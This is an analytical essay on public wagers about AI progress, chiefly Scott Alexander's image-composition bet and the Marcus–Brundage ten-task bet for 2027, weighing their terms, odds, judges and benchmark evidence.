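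The training-run criterion could be read as counting either the price of the chips or the cost of renting them. At $25,000 or more per chip, xAI's 100,000 chips were worth at least $2.5 billion, well over the $1 billion limit. But cloud vendors usually rent out hardware instead of selling it, and at $2.50 per chip-hour, three months of rent would come to about $540 million, well under the limit. Barnett thought the billion had to be spent on a single model, which favors counting rent. No known run had reached even a thousandth of the alternative limit of 10³⁰ operations.

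Both companies' systems solved five of the six olympiad problems, but they wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. The IMO Grand Challenge, which a group of researchers proposed in 2019, requires proofs that a computer can check, from an open-source program released before the contest begins. No system won on those terms in 2025. Even so, Barnett and Besiroglu's opponents would have had the better argument. The bet added only the condition that the AI must not have seen the questions, which suggests that everyone cared about the mathematics and not the software license. One of the winners had accepted early payment on the condition that he could reverse it if events turned out unexpectedly.

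*Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2030?* covers a second offer, with the same seven events, a deadline four years later and odds of 3 to 1 in the skeptics' favor. Forecasters on that question gave Matthew and Tamay about a 2% chance of winning. On a related question, listed on the page for the 2026 bet, the forecast was a 7% chance that Caplan would win his bet.

The table also shows a split between tests and physical tasks. A developer can let a model attempt a million mathematics problems overnight and reward it for each correct answer. A robot learning to put away plates has to practice in real time, with real plates or an imperfect simulation of them, and the criterion does not allow it to break any. Yet in 2022, a gold medal in mathematics probably looked harder to most people than this chore. A panelist had named almost the same chore to Yudkowsky as something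 AI could not manage within two years, and AI still could not do it long after those two years had passed. Driving is similar, since a car that handles 99% of situations still makes too many mistakes.

The bet counted every event equally, so the skeptics would have lost on two test results alone, even if robots had made no progress. AGI as defined here has to be flexible and dependable across tasks, so the events that did not occur are better evidence of whether it is near than the bet's outcome, at least for physical tasks.

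### Alexander's five pictures

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made his bet in June 2022 with a commenter called Vitor. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, which drew pictures from written prompts. The pictures usually included the right things but often combined them wrongly. When a prompt mentioned an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut.

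DALL-E 2 lacked compositionality, the ability to understand or build a whole from its parts and the relations between them. Cremer and Whittlestone had put a similar ability first among their three warning signs. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix most of the problem. Vitor thought the mistakes showed that the system had no internal model of the world, and said that truly fixing them seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building AGI.

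They bet $100 on five prompts. On 1 June 2025, the best image model available would generate ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would settle any disagreement.

| Scene | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, December 2024 | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 |
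|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: a child crosses a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | No | Disputed | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox that is wearing lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
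| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball | No | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

After three months, Alexander (2022) declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He had persuaded Google to run the prompts on its model Imagen, and he counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Google had announced Imagen in May, so he concluded that AI could probably draw the scenes before he and Vitor made the bet. Another Google model, Parti, got only two of the scenes right in its ten tries, and a third in the eleventh picture.

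Many readers disagreed. Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI, a company that employs people to evaluate AI output, had his staff check the pictures. They accepted only the one of the cat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, and the robot with the basketball didn't look much like a farmer and wasn't really in a cathedral. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

Chen's team checked again in January 2024. Chen reported in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that nine of DALL-E 3's ten cat pictures were right, but that most of its basketballs looked more orange than red. DALL-E 3 passed two scenes, one short of the three needed to win. The community forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) stood at 90%, but the question resolved as "No". The question was whether a model would win "to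 Edwin Chen's satisfaction", so forecasters had to predict how strict Chen would be as well as how good the pictures would be.

By late 2024, judging was delaying the bet's settlement more than the technology was. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a reader scored Google's next model at four out of five, using only four pictures per prompt. Alexander gave similar pictures three out of five, which would still have been enough to win. He could not reach Chen to confirm the result, so he let the bet run to its deadline.

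Alexander (2025) reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that on 1 June 2025 ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly at the first attempt. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Some readers still saw an orange ball, and another complained that the dark lines in the stained glass did not join up the way the metal strips in a real window must. Neither complaint could change the result, since Alexander needed only three correct scenes to win.

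The rules required much less than ChatGPT 4o delivered. Three correct pictures out of fifty could have won the bet. A model that gets each scene right only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct picture of a scene in ten tries, and about a 77% chance of passing on three or more scenes. Alexander could therefore have won with a model that had not mastered the task.

Vitor admitted that he had been too pessimistic about progress, "but not by a lot". He pointed out that he would have won with a two-year deadline. In hindsight, he thought the prompts were slightly too easy, but that he had been right to focus on compositionality. As an example from outside image generation, he described asking the chatbot Claude to add a small feature to a program. Claude explained its changes well, but the program it returned did not run and was about half the length of the original.

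Vitor was also hurt by the way Alexander claimed victory in 2022. Nobody had asked him whether he agreed with the scoring, and he woke up to find hundreds of strangers discussing his defeat. Alexander wrote that they had agreed to let robots replace humans in the images, but Vitor said they never had.

Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but thought the bet was a poor one. His article *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* argues that AI companies can always train a model on examples of a known problem, but that this does not give it a general solution. He asked ChatGPT 4o for a picture of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. In one picture the man had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus offered Alexander a new bet that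 such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

ChatGPT 4o's success probably did not come from special training on the five prompts. Alexander said that image models did about as well on other prompts of the same difficulty, and readers who tried a few agreed. But he found that ChatGPT 4o could not quite manage a harder prompt, in which a fox wearing lipstick held a basketball, read a newspaper with a given headline and carried a raven with a key. He compared this failure to a person forgetting some of a long list of instructions after hearing it once. In his view, understanding is just pattern matching that goes deep enough.

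The bet's criterion was met, but ChatGPT 4o still failed when a scene contained more unusual parts, so the result does not show that AI had mastered compositionality by mid-2025. The result still counts against Vitor's original claim, because either these scenes never required the "AI-complete" ability he had in mind, or that ability is much easier to build than AGI.

### Rules that would have worked better

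Alexander and Vitor could have found most of the problems with their bet on the first day. If Gwern had scored a few dozen of DALL-E 2's pictures before they bet, they would have learned how red a ball had to be to pass, and they could have decided whether a robot counted as a farmer. Two sides can also agree on a judge much more easily before either knows whom a strict ruling would hurt.

Caplan and Barnett dealt best with the problem of known questions. Their terms described where the exams would come from, and some of the exams did not exist yet, so nobody could train an AI on those in advance. Alexander and Vitor could have done something similar by publishing two sample prompts and asking Gwern to write the real ones on the day of the test.

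Barnett and Besiroglu relied on other people's tests, so they depended on what AI companies chose to publish. Companies lose interest in a test once their models do well on it or they find errors in it. Barnett himself wrote that he might avoid losing if people stopped reporting results on the tests he had chosen. A four-year bet should specify who will run each test if nobody else does, and what happens if the answer key is wrong.

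Early concessions can cause less confusion than early claims of victory. When Barnett conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the deadline, onlookers learned that a skeptic had changed his mind, which is the main thing a bet on AI is supposed to show. Caplan kept his bet open because he still had a small chance of winning, but he admitted just as frankly that he had been wrong.

None of the three bets required the loser to take a position on AGI. Caplan told The Guardian that GPT-4 had advanced much faster than he expected and that its economic effects would be bigger and come sooner. But he added that he had expected very little effect, so the effect could be ten times as large as he had thought and still not be huge.

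## The bet on the end of 2027: its terms, odds and judges

Gary Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage runs until the end of 2027. Its ten tasks come from offers Marcus made to Elon Musk over the previous two and a half years. He wrote some of the tasks to test a claim about AGI and others to test a claim about AI that surpasses every human. This mixture affects who is likely to win and what the result will prove.

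### The offers to Musk

In May 2022 Musk wrote that 2029 felt like "a pivotal year" and that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by then, according to The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022). Marcus replied the next day with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. He doubted that seven years would be enough. He argued that AI handled common situations well because it had plenty of data on them, but did badly in rare ones, as when a Tesla driving itself to its owner hit a $3 million jet in a mostly empty airport a few weeks earlier. Marcus also thought that engineers had no good method for building systems with many interacting abilities, since fixing one fault often caused another.

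He defined AGI much as it is defined here. Shane Legg, the DeepMind co-founder whom Marcus credits with the term's current meaning, said he was happy with this. To turn the definition into a test, Marcus adapted five tasks from a piece he had just written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motivations
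- read a novel and reliably answer similar questions, going beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description or by talking to a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together
- formalize arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these in 2029. Marcus reasoned that nobody could call AI general if it managed only one or two. In June 2024 he added that a single system had to do all three. Under the original wording, Musk could have won with three narrow programs, one that summarized films, one that wrote code and one that formalized proofs.

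Marcus first offered $100,000. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched it, and within a week other supporters had raised the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside the one between Kapor and Kurzweil. Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that Musk should take the bet if he believed what he had said, but he did not reply. His silence is only weak evidence that he had doubts, because even if he was confident, half a million dollars meant very little to him and losing to a persistent critic would have been embarrassing.

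The 2024 challenge was over Musk's guess that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. The stake started at $1 million, and Hankejh then proposed $10 million. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus listed things he thought AI would be unable to do by that date, though he admitted it might manage some of them, but not all. The test was very demanding, but Musk's claim was very strong, and an AI smarter than every human ought to be able to do what the best humans do.

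Musk's prediction for 2025 did not come true. The best evidence in its favor is that AI systems achieved a gold-medal score on that year's mathematical olympiad, which few people could match. But even in 2026, people often had to step in when OpenAI's automated research intern did longer tasks, which is the strongest evidence against the prediction. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, a small site that tracks public predictions, also lists it as a miss.

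On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) complained that Musk had just moved his old date back by two years. Marcus offered him another $1 million bet, and again Musk did not respond. The new prediction has the same deadline as Marcus's bet with Brundage, and both leave out physical work. If Musk is right, AI will be able to do all ten tasks in that bet, and Brundage will win easily.

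Others have been more willing to bet against Marcus. Nathan Young has a bet with him about Waymo's and Tesla's driverless taxis. The Metaculus question *Who will win the bet Gary Marcus vs Nathan Young* (2025) closes on 31 December 2026. Its eight forecasters put Marcus's chance of winning at about 66%.

### What Brundage agreed to

Brundage left OpenAI two months before he and Marcus announced their bet on 30 December 2024. He expected very rapid progress by default, but was not sure it was desirable and thought there should be "brakes". Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI systems can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

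Marcus and Brundage describe the list as four tasks for ordinary adults, two for experts and four at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. The tasks appear in that order.

| Task | Level | In the 2022 offer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Ordinary adult | Yes |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Yes |
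| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary adult | No |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | No |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Expert | No |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Expert | Yes |
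| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | Human limit | No |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays with little or no human involvement | Human limit | No |
| Make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Human limit | No |
| Formalize arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature | Human limit | Yes |

The labels are approximate. Under a later clarification, the biographies and obituaries must match those in the *New York Times* in length and quality, which most ordinary adults could not manage.

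Marcus and Brundage dropped only one of the five original tasks, the cook. They excluded physical tasks because they did not want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. The exclusion probably helped Brundage, since AI did much better on the mathematics tests than on the dishwashing task in the bet that Barnett and Besiroglu offered in 2022. But it also means that an AI could win the bet for him without being able to act in the physical world.

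### What the judges have to decide

A panel of judges will settle the bet. Marcus and Brundage must both approve its members, but the terms don't name any. Marcus wrote in the comments under their announcement that he was not a judge. The judges can consult anyone they like and take months to decide. Marcus and Brundage would be wise to choose the panel early, since each can reject the other's candidates.

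The judges must decide whether AI could do each task by the end of 2027 at a modest cost, even if no company has demonstrated it. The bettors suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task as a guide. Without this rule, Brundage could lose a point on a task such as writing obituaries only because nobody saw a profit in building a system for it.

Somebody has to show what is feasible, but the terms don't specify who pays for this. At the suggested limit, trying all ten tasks would cost $10 million and take 100 person-weeks, for a bet that directs $22,000 to charity. The judges will therefore probably have to estimate what an untested system could have done. Marcus benefits if they insist on a demonstration, and Brundage benefits if they accept a plausible extrapolation from what AI has already done.

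They also have to decide whether the AI is general enough. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but the terms allow some tailoring to each task, on the grounds that people don't write great screenplays without ever having seen a film. This is looser than the single-system rule that Marcus added to his offer to Musk six months earlier. One language model with different instructions and tools for each task would probably qualify. It is unclear whether three or four different models would.

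One reader complained that the terms don't address repeatability, so Brundage's side could pick a lucky success. Suppose a system invents a case in half of its legal briefs. If it writes three, there is an 88% chance that at least one will have no invented cases, but no sensible lawyer would rely on the system. The word "reliably" appears in the tasks about novels and code, but not in the one about briefs. The judges could solve this by setting the number of attempts and the pass mark for each task before testing.

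Only the mathematics task has a numerical pass mark, which came from the mathematician Daniel Litt's objection that an "arbitrary" proof could depend on hundreds of pages of earlier work that nobody has formalized. After Litt discussed this with Davis, who originally framed the task, the bettors limited it to proofs that rely on theorems and definitions already in libraries of formal mathematics. A proof may also use other papers if the AI can trace its steps back to those libraries by reading no more than *N* extra pages. The bettors have not given a value for *N*.

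The AI must formalize the proofs in 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. The bettors called this a softening, but a perfect score is still hard. A system that succeeds on 95% of suitable papers would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. It would need to succeed on about 97% to have an even chance. The judges also have the final say on this task, so they might forgive a failure if the paper itself contained a mistake.

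### What the odds reveal about the bettors

If Brundage's chance of winning is *p*, his expected gain in dollars is 2,000*p* − 20,000(1 − *p*). He breaks even when *p* is 10/11, or about 91%. Considering only the money, the bet was worth taking only if he was at least that confident.

Marcus comes out ahead on average if his chance of winning is more than 1 in 11, or about 9%. The odds set only a lower limit on his confidence, since he could have accepted them whether he thought he had a 10% chance or was almost certain to win. After the announcement, he and Brundage added a note saying that the odds reflected Brundage's confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them.

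The odds are weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than they appear, because both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins. Brundage will give away $20,000 either way, and the bet decides only which man chooses the charity for the combined $22,000.

Suppose Brundage thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as a dollar given to his own. Losing would cost him the equivalent of $4,000, because his $20,000 would do a fifth less good. Winning would gain him the equivalent of $400, because Marcus's $2,000 would do more good. The ratio is still ten to one, so he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even, but the stakes are a fifth as large. If both men would choose the same charity, neither has any money at stake.

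Marcus and Brundage still have their reputations at stake. They wrote that they wanted to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions, and a public mistake can hurt people who make a living from their judgment about AI. But this harm is harder to put a number on, so it is harder to calculate how confident Brundage must have been.

### Why Brundage needs a prize-caliber success

If the ten tasks were independent and each had the same chance *q* of success, the chance that AI could do at least eight would be *q*¹⁰ + 10*q*⁹(1 − *q*) + 45*q*⁸(1 − *q*)². Brundage would break even if *q* were about 89%. If all ten tasks depended on one ability, so that AI could do either all of them or none, he would break even if *q* were 91%. So when the tasks are equally likely, how closely they are linked makes little difference to the break-even chance for each task.

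But following the plot of a film is much easier than making a Nobel-caliber discovery. Brundage can still win if AI fails two tasks, but not three, so AI must succeed at one or more of the three prize tasks (the Pulitzer books, the Oscar screenplays and the Nobel discoveries). Even if AI were certain to do the other seven, it would need a 55% chance of success at each prize task for Brundage to break even, assuming that the three are independent.

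Every failure on an easier task makes this much worse:

| Other seven tasks that AI can do | Prize tasks it must also do | Chance each prize task needs for Brundage to break even | Chance each needs for him to have a 17% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | At least 1 | 55% | 6% |
| 6 | At least 2 | 81% | 26% |
| 5 | All 3 | 97% | 55% |
| 4 or fewer | He cannot win | — | — |

Brundage would also be worse off if the prize tasks were linked, because he would have fewer independent chances of a success. Books and screenplays both require a long, original story, so AI might learn to write both at about the same time. If these two succeeded or failed together and the scientific discovery were independent, each of the three tasks would need a 70% chance of success, even if the other seven were certain. If all three succeeded or failed together, each would need a 91% chance.

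Readers noticed immediately that these tasks demand more than AGI. One told Marcus that he had probably got a good deal, and another wanted to bet on his side even if AI had to complete only six or seven of the tasks. Very few people could write a Pulitzer-caliber book, and probably nobody could do eight of the ten tasks. An AI that only matched a capable adult at everything would be AGI as defined here, but Brundage would still lose the bet.

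The prize tasks make more sense as a reply to Musk's 2024 claim about AI smarter than any human. Marcus and Brundage say they took the list from two earlier sets of examples, one for AGI and one for intelligence on a par with leading humans. They agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. That is reasonable, but they did not say that fewer than eight would show that AI had not become general.

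If a single system at the end of 2027 could do the seven tasks that don't require prize-caliber work but none of those that do, Marcus would win his bet with Brundage. But that system could follow films and novels, write the code and formalize the proofs, which are four of the five tasks Marcus offered Musk in 2022. Marcus asked for only three of the five then, so the system would meet his earlier criterion for AGI while failing the later one.

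An onlooker would therefore learn much more from Brundage's victory than from his defeat. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near, and that AI has a 30% chance of doing eight tasks in time if it is near and a 2% chance if it is not. Her estimate that AGI is near would rise to 79% if Brundage won but fall only to 15% if Marcus won. These numbers are invented, but any similar ones would give the same pattern, because the test is so hard that AI will probably fail it whether or not AGI is near.

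### Forecasts and Marcus's own count

A week after the announcement, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. At that probability, he could expect to lose about $16,000, ignoring the pledge. Yet on a related question, forecasters gave AI a 96% chance of achieving more than two of Marcus's five earlier tasks before 2030. They also gave it a 99% chance of passing the novel task by then and a 90% chance of passing the proof task.

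These forecasts are compatible because the earlier tasks have a later deadline and do not require prize-caliber work. If AI were certain to do seven tasks and had a 6% chance at each prize task, Brundage could have a 17% chance of winning. In effect, forecasters expected Marcus to win the bet Brundage had accepted and to lose the one Musk had ignored, at least if the judges did not apply the single-system rule strictly.

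The forecasts date from January 2025, before AI systems reached gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad. Those scores are better evidence that AI will manage the proof task than that it will write Pulitzer-caliber books, which remain Brundage's main problem.

Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and said he would not be shocked if AI reliably solved none. In September 2025, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the probability that any AI would solve more than four that year at 28%, in a related question listed in *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*.

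*2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts by several people, concluded that Marcus was right. It suggested that AI could perhaps pass the reading task, but not any four of the tasks. Marcus himself wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that no system had solved more than four, "or maybe any". He also predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

On 2 September 2026, Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved still seemed to be "approximately zero". If he is right, AI would have to go from almost none of the tasks to eight in the remaining sixteen months. He pointed out that AI still makes things up, which could make it fail the tasks on films, biographies and legal briefs. He also thought it could not write novels or articles worthy of a Pulitzer.

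But Marcus is judging his own bet, and he did not go through the tasks one by one. His count may also be stricter than the bet's terms. He counted what AI had already solved, while the judges may credit a task that AI could do with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The terms for biographies rule out only "obvious" hallucinations, so a minor error might not matter. A more generous judge could count several of the easier tasks as done. But Brundage would still be one short even if that judge accepted all seven tasks outside the prize group.

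## Judging the 2027 tasks that ordinary adults and professionals can do

Marcus counts approximately none of the ten tasks as solved. His count is easiest to check on the first six, which ordinary adults or professionals can do, because researchers and companies have tried AI on something close to each. AI has had some success at all six, so the dispute is mostly about how often it has to succeed.

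An AI that can do a task may still be unreliable, meaning that it fails on many attempts. Marcus and Brundage included the word "reliably" in the tasks on novels and code, and "almost any" in the task on video games. The tasks on films, obituaries and legal briefs contain neither term, so the judges have more room to accept a few good examples as success.

A few successes are weak evidence of reliability. A system that fails 30% of the time will succeed three times in a row about one time in three. To show that an AI succeeds at least 90% of the time, a tester would need about 29 successes in a row, since a system with a lower success rate would have such a streak less than 5% of the time. To show a rate of at least 99%, the tester would need about 300.

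One test requires a model to find figures in spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's own account in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If the questions were equally hard, it would be right about 91% of the time on a single attempt. Someone who asked each question only once might therefore think the system was nearly ready to use, but asking five times would produce at least one wrong answer to more than a third of the questions.

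### Films and novels

In the film task, an AI must watch a mainstream film it has not seen before, without reading reviews. It must follow the plot twists, "know when to laugh", explain the characters' motivations, and summarize the film without giving spoilers or making anything up.

AI does well on questions about shorter videos. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 85% on Video-MME, a multiple-choice test on 900 videos lasting 11 seconds to an hour. But a question about an hour-long video may concern only one scene, and a model can answer it without following the story.

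In *Movie Facts and Fibs* (2025), Emmanouil Zaranis and colleagues came closer to what the bet requires. They wrote more than 850 pairs of claims about more than 50 full-length films. One claim in each pair is true and the other is plausible but false, and a model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so guessing scores 25%. The claims concern things viewers remember without rewatching, such as why a character did something. Even the best commercial models did much worse than people.

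Models can also answer questions about a film they haven't been shown. In *InfiniBench*, a test on films and television shows, Kirolos Ataallah and colleagues found that models scored surprisingly well when given little more than the title. A model trained on web text can explain the twist in *The Sixth Sense* from plot summaries alone. The judges could avoid this by using a film on the day it opens.

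Knowing when to laugh is harder to grade. The judges could record a preview audience and check whether the AI picks the moments when most people laughed. Viewers don't all laugh at the same things, so a fair pass mark would be how well one viewer's laughter predicts everyone else's.

The film task is partly met. This verdict is only moderately certain because the best tests on full-length films used models from 2025, and newer models may do much better.

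For the novel task, an AI must "reliably answer questions" about a new mainstream novel, including questions that go beyond the literal text. Marzena Karpinska and colleagues tested this in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), using pairs of true and false claims that readers wrote about 67 mostly recent novels. Human readers judged 97% of the pairs correctly, compared with 56% for GPT-4o, the best model. Models did worse when a claim depended on the whole book than when a single sentence settled it. They also often gave a wrong explanation for a right answer, as some systems did on Winograd schemas.

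Newer models are much better at reading long stories. In the spring of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 correctly answered more than 90% of the questions on stories about as long as a typical novel in Fiction.LiveBench, a test by the writing site Fiction.live. The two tests have different questions, so the difference between 56% and 90% doesn't measure progress.

The judges would learn little about how well a model reads by asking it about a famous novel, because it may have memorized much of the text. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce short passages at least half of the time.

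The judges also have to decide how many mistakes "reliably" allows. A model that is right 93% of the time would answer ten questions in a row correctly 48% of the time. Even a reader who is right 97% of the time would do so only 74% of the time, so requiring a perfect score would be too strict. A better rule would require the AI to make no more mistakes than ordinary readers of the same book.

The novel task is partly met, with moderate confidence. Today's best models can very probably answer most questions about a new novel, but the published tests don't show that they match the 97% that human readers scored. The task would be met if its wording didn't include "reliably".

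### Obituaries fit for the *New York Times*

For this task, an AI must write "engaging" brief biographies and obituaries of the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*, without "obvious hallucinations" that have no basis in reliable sources.

In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues split AI-written biographies into individual claims and checked each against Wikipedia, which supported only 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5, with web search, got about 1% of its claims wrong on biography prompts from the same test, compared with almost 6% for o3.

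At a 1% error rate, an obituary with 100 factual claims would have one error on average and a 37% chance of having none. At 6%, it would almost always contain an error. But a wrong middle initial probably would not count as an "obvious" hallucination, though an invented marriage surely would.

More recent error rates are hard to interpret. OpenAI gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, changed it to 2% the same day and later changed it back, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how many questions the test contained. On a knowledge test by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, the rate fell from 92% for the previous model to 51% for Astra. That test measures how often a model guesses wrongly on questions it lacks the answer to, not on all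 questions. A model that can search for the answer should do much better.

Search doesn't prevent every mistake, though. In 2025 journalists from 22 public broadcasters reviewed about 3,000 answers from popular AI assistants to questions about the news, and found a significant problem in 45% of them and a major factual one in 20%. One assistant named Francis as the current pope months after his death, the kind of mistake that would matter in an obituary. The journalists tested free consumer versions, not the best system that somebody could build for the task.

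"Quality in the New York Times" can't mean perfection, because the *Times* makes mistakes too. Its appraisal of the broadcaster Walter Cronkite after his death in 2009 contained at least seven errors, including the wrong date for the first moon landing.

Good prose may be a bigger obstacle than accuracy. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, mentioned "how poor AI agents' writing still is" in *Planned Obsolescence* (August 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called AIs "remarkably bad" at writing in *AI #196* (late November 2026). OpenAI describes the prose of GPT-6.2 Astra as more direct and less padded than before, but it has a commercial interest in saying so.

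A *Times* reporter also phones the family to confirm the death and ask about the person's life. An AI that works only from the web could write a good obituary of a senator, but it would find little about a retired engineer who never gave an interview.

This task has been partly met (fairly high confidence). AI can write short biographies with few factual errors, but there is little evidence that it can match the best newspaper obituaries. The judges could mix AI obituaries with unpublished ones by *Times* writers and ask experienced editors to rate them without knowing who wrote each one.

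### Learning a game without instructions

For the game task, an AI must learn the basics of "almost any new video game" in minutes or hours, then solve original puzzles set in the game's world. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games released in March 2026 by ARC Prize, a nonprofit founded by Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet.

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. According to *Schema* (2026), which describes an AI agent for such games, 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize keeps another 110 hidden, half for its own tests and half for competitions, so AI companies cannot train on them directly.

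*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, explains that ARC Prize scores each level an AI completes by comparing the number of actions it took with a human baseline. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns a quarter of the marks, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. A very low score can therefore mean that an AI failed to finish the levels or finished some of them very inefficiently.

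The best model scored about 0.5% when the games came out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls its tools and what it remembers between moves.

ARC Prize's standard harness treats every company's model alike. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses long histories so they fit into the model's memory.

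The standard harness is a bit like making someone play chess with only a notepad to remember the game by. A good player would learn to write excellent notes, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to do this. But people who play an unfamiliar game remember what they were thinking a minute ago. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made a similar case in July for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

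The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even at the lowest reasoning setting, "none", but only 62.7% in the standard harness at the highest setting. Memory was therefore a large part of what held the model back, but not the only part, since Astra scored eight times as high as Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness.

The 99.9% result should count for the bet because the judges have to decide what is feasible, and remembering one's own reasoning is a general ability that helps in any game. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival companies can't use OpenAI's adapter, but fairness between companies matters only when ranking their models.

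With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even when the AI solved a game.

The LessWrong user momom2 objected in *momom2's shortform* that the scoring makes humans look better than they are. A game qualified if at least two of ten people solved it, so the claim that humans can solve every game does not mean that a typical person can. momom2 estimated that the average person would score between 40 and 80%. This makes the gap between humans and AI in March smaller than in the headline figures. The objection does not weaken Astra's result, because the baseline leaves out everyone who gave up.

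The games cover only a small part of "almost any new video game". They are turn-based, the same move always has the same effect, and each has a fixed goal. ARC Prize acknowledges that they lack the complexity of the real world. Most commercial games have sound, and many have three-dimensional spaces or enemies that act while the player is thinking.

Cotra's forecasts cover games of this more ordinary kind. In January 2026 she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that AI had about an 80% chance of playing *Pokémon*, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year, with only a general-purpose harness and no special training. She gave it about a 20% chance of winning as often as a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game that had not come out yet.

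By August she considered the *Pokémon* forecast fulfilled. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished *Pokémon Red* in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which she thought was not far from the time a child would need.

Cotra judged that AI had not reached the *Slay the Spire 2* milestone. Agents with a harness built for the game won 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. Her January wording required AI to match "a top player", while her August wording required it to match a top player with 50 hours of practice. AI fell short of even the easier August standard, so the change did not affect the result.

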